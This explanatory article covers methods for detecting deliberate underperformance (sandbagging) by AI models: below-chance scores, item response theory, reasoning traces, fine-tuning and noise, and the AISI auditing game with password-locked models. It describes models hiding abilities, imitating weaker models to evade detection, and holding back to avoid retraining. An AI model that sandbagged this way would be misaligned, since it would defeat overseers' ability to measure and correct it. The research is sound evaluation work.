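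Fitting a search budget works for an engine weakened by a shorter search, but not for one that searches fully and then picks worse moves. In the earlier example of budget fitting, a player forks 10% of the time after a one-ply search and 90% of the time after a three-ply search. An engine limited to one ply will fork in 10% of the positions, and the fit will correctly give it a one-ply budget. If another engine always searches three plies but its handicap makes it fork only half the time, the fit will wrongly attribute half of its moves to one-ply searches.

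Non-diagnostic positions could expose this handicap, but only because it is random. If the engine searched three plies and then played the move a one-ply planner would have played, its moves would not reveal the extra search.

### Scoring below chance

Testers have therefore looked for other signs of underperformance. Suppose a model gets 10 answers right on a test of 100 questions with four options each. Guessing would give 25 on average, with a standard deviation of

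√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3,

so the score is about 3.5 standard deviations below chance. A guesser would do this badly only about once in 7,300 tests. The natural explanation is that the model knew many of the right answers and avoided them. Failure usually says little about what a system can do, but a failure this extreme is evidence of ability.

The idea comes from clinical tests for people who may be feigning an impairment. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that each question on these tests usually has two options, so someone who really can't answer gets about half the questions right. Anyone who does significantly worse must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. But people who are faking rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

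A very low score can also have innocent causes. A model may favor one letter, whatever the question. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* that a model whose choices are unrelated to the right answers can score as low as the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. If A is right for only 10 of the 100 questions, a model that always answers A will score 10. Badly formatted answers may count as wrong, and questions built around popular misconceptions can mislead an honest model into scoring below chance.

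Cacioli told three small open models to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions in four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F 58% of the time, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options, and Gan and colleagues report that the model's preference for certain positions hardly changed.

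Two of Cacioli's models scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when told to pick the option least likely to be correct. They could identify right answers well enough to avoid them, but didn't use that ability when told only to underperform.

Larger models do use it. Gan and colleagues gave 250 four-option questions to Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and told the models to answer a given percentage correctly.

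| Requested score (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| 80 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 60 | 98.0 | 91.6 |
| 40 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | Not tested |

A score of 1.2% is three right answers, while a model that always chose the rarest letter in the key would get 59. This is overwhelming evidence that the models were avoiding right answers, though here they were following instructions. They were also bad at hitting the target, perhaps because they were given each question separately and couldn't keep count.

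The test detects deliberate underperformance only if a model scores too far below chance to be guessing. Claude's 22.4% is 56 right answers, which guessing could easily produce. With a different prompt, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.8% to 32%, which is above chance and so wouldn't have triggered the test.

### Errors that don't follow difficulty

A weak system should fail mostly on hard questions. If a system misses easy questions but solves hard ones, it may be choosing which ones to fail. Testers can measure this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives the probability of a right answer as

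1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the person or model taking the test, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak.

A model with θ = 0 should solve an easy question (a = 2, b = −1) 88% of the time and a hard one (a = 2, b = 1) 12% of the time. It is therefore about 55 times as likely to solve only the easy question as only the hard one, although both results give a score of one out of two. Adding up such evidence over a whole test shows how unusual a model's pattern of errors is for its score.

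In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on safety questions. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. The test caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behavior on only some questions, but missed most of those that changed it on every question. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate can catch some of the missed cases, provided the model answered honestly when the earlier estimate was made. The experiment tested exaggerated caution, so it is only indirect evidence about hidden abilities.

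The researchers set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models, which is a high rate if underperformance is rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models are underperforming selectively. The test would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only about 7% of the flagged models would be underperforming selectively. An ordinary model may have an unusual pattern of answers because it has memorized some hard questions, or because its training didn't cover some questions that are easy for most models.

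### Visible work and admissions

A long, competent solution that ends in a wrong answer can suggest deliberate underperformance, because the model seems able to do the work. Length alone is weak evidence, though, because models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. A more specific check would be to cut the reasoning short and see whether the model already had the right answer. Even if it did, it may have switched to the wrong one by mistake.

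Models sometimes write that they intend to underperform. This is much better evidence of a motive than poor performance alone, although they may not carry out the intention. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models on coding tasks stated this intention in their reasoning and then wrote correct code. A model may also decide to underperform without leaving any trace in the text, because current models can do much more reasoning than that decision requires without writing it down.

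Asking a model directly is less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave three false admissions, including that its developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model on tests. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave six.

### Scores that rise after retraining or disturbance

Testers can also change the system and see whether its score rises. If a model's chemistry or programming score jumps after training on a single worked example, it probably had the ability already, because one example can't teach it much. Testers can also add random noise to a network's weights. This should normally make its answers worse, but it may also disrupt whatever is making the network hold back. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that noise sometimes raised the scores of models that were holding back, but tended to lower the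 scores of models that weren't.

A rise in the score shows that the original test underestimated the model, but it doesn't show why. The model may have misunderstood the required format or used a poor method, and one example can fix either problem. In noise experiments, chance alone will also produce some improvement, because researchers try several noise levels and report the best score.

### What no analysis of the answers can show

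Suppose a strong system holds back so well that its answers, including any written reasoning, have the same probability distribution as a weak system's in every condition the tester tries. By Bayes' rule, observing those answers doesn't change the odds that the system is strong rather than weak. A detector that uses only the answers must therefore flag both systems equally often. If it catches the strong system 80% of the time, it also wrongly flags the weak one 80% of the time. Budget fitting also uses only the answers, so it would give both systems the same range of estimates.

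The argument applies only to the conditions the tester tried. The systems still differ in what they can do, so they may behave differently under a new condition, such as one where the strong system has a reason to do well. Training may also bring out the hidden ability, and the systems' internal activity may differ even when their answers don't.

Imitating a weaker system perfectly is very hard. The stronger system has to fail the questions the weaker one would fail, give the same wrong answers, and vary its answers by the same amount when the tester repeats a question. Its scores also have to respond to hints, examples and extra time as the weaker system's would, including under conditions the tester thinks of later.

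Gan and colleagues measured how far a weakened model falls short of this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reach chosen scores and compared it with a smaller model from the same family that scored about the same on multiple-choice questions.

| | Weakened model (%) | Smaller model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75 | 73 |
| Easiest third | 78 | 83 |
| Middle third | 80 | 87 |
| Hardest third | 41 | 15 |

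The two models' overall scores nearly matched, but the weakened model solved far more hard questions than the smaller one. If a model solved 16 out of 40 hard questions, the evidence would favor the weakened model over the smaller one by about 1,500 to 1. The weakened model imitated the smaller one's errors more closely. Two people classified the models' reasoning errors by type and found almost the same mix in both. The models also made similar errors when calling software tools, although a second model family gave no clear result on this task.

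In practice, though, a system can imitate a weaker one imperfectly and still go undetected, because testers ask a limited number of questions and may miss small differences. They also rarely know how a weaker version of a new system would fail, so they can't calculate odds like 1,500 to 1. A system that has to work out what a weaker one would say may use extra reasoning, some of which might be visible. If training has built the imitation into its weights, as with Maia-2's weaker settings, it may need no extra computation.

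### Ten methods in an auditing game

The most direct comparison of detection methods is a contest that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the research organization FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five language models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the input contained a certain "password", which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. A second team had to identify those two models without knowing the passwords. It could compare all five with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

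The three honest models were meant to cause false alarms. One overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the testers spent 160 person-hours on the models but weren't allowed to train them. They classified only one of the five correctly, finding one underperforming model but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. They put the probability that the copy of their own trusted model was underperforming at 95%, although the rules rewarded confident answers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly and again missed one of the underperforming models.

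The table summarizes the ten methods, including some that the researchers tried only after the game, when they knew which models were which.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Output | Missed one underperforming model and raised many false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Output | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Output | No more incriminating for underperforming models than for honest ones |
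| Probes for deception | Internal activity | Correct about one model, but with false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | Internal activity | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activity into simpler features | Internal activity | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have identified the models |
| Adding noise | Weights | Small and inconsistent gains, also in models that weren't underperforming |
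| Training on one example of the tested task | Training | Restored full performance in both models, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on a different task | Training | Worked for the model that underperformed broadly, but not for the one that did so on a single task |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Training | No improvement |

The false alarms show how easily ordinary mistakes look deliberate. An AI agent reading the transcripts found "strong evidence of sandbagging" in the honest model with the double negatives. It cited impossible arithmetic, such as 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9, and flagged a score of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. Deception probes also reacted to the double negatives. Some honest models did better after prompts unrelated to the task.

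Training on one example worked best, but the size of the improvement was hard to interpret. It raised one underperforming model's score on hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password. This result comes from after the game because the testers ran out of time to try it. An honest model gained 10 points on science questions, as did the trusted comparison model on reasoning tasks. Honest models gained most in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

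Adding noise raised scores much less than the 2024 results had suggested. On average, the best score with noise was 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 times on tasks where they weren't. For models that had only been prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Results on prompted models may therefore make a method look better than it is.

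A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was holding back. Training the model on an example of a correct solution raises its score in either case, so Taylor and colleagues recommend this training to remove underperformance. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, argues that detection still matters because a model that underperforms deliberately may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that some open-ended tasks have no clearly correct solution to use as an example.

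The game can't provide reliable detection rates, because it involved one team of testers and ten models, counting five from a practice round. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the testers caught one of the two underperforming models and didn't accuse any honest ones. Real cases might be easier or harder to detect. The models in the game had learned directly when to fail, whereas a model that has to decide for itself might reveal that decision in its reasoning. But it might also resist retraining, for instance by doing well whenever it recognizes that it is being trained. The forum post *auditing games for sandbagging paper* says that the game's underperforming models probably weren't different enough from honest models that simply hadn't shown their full ability.

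### Prompted and spontaneous cases

There is strong evidence that models can underperform when told to. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that models can underperform subtly, including open models several generations behind the leading ones.

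In the same report, AISI looked for spontaneous cases by using an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models reasoning about an intention to underperform. It found none, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Assuming the monitor would have recognized such reasoning, it probably occurred in fewer than one in 900 transcripts, because at that rate a random sample of 2,700 would include no cases only about 5% of the time. The search can't rule out underperformance that models didn't mention, and it covers only models released by October 2025.

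Monitors also have trouble distinguishing deliberate underperformance from error. AISI found that for small models, probes of internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the output became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both did worse on a more complex task with a larger model. Models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which may be why monitors raise more false alarms on them. Testers often most need to know a model's limits on these tasks.

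*Propensities Please* (2026) instead gives a model a reason to underperform. The researchers retrain the model on invented documents so that it believes its developers can catch and modify dangerous models. They then give it data-analysis questions and tell it that it has answered 10 correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to retraining that removes some of its abilities. If it does worse under these conditions, it is willing to hold back when it believes a high score would have bad consequences for it. This wouldn't show that it had underperformed on any real test, but it would give testers a reason to distrust its low scores.
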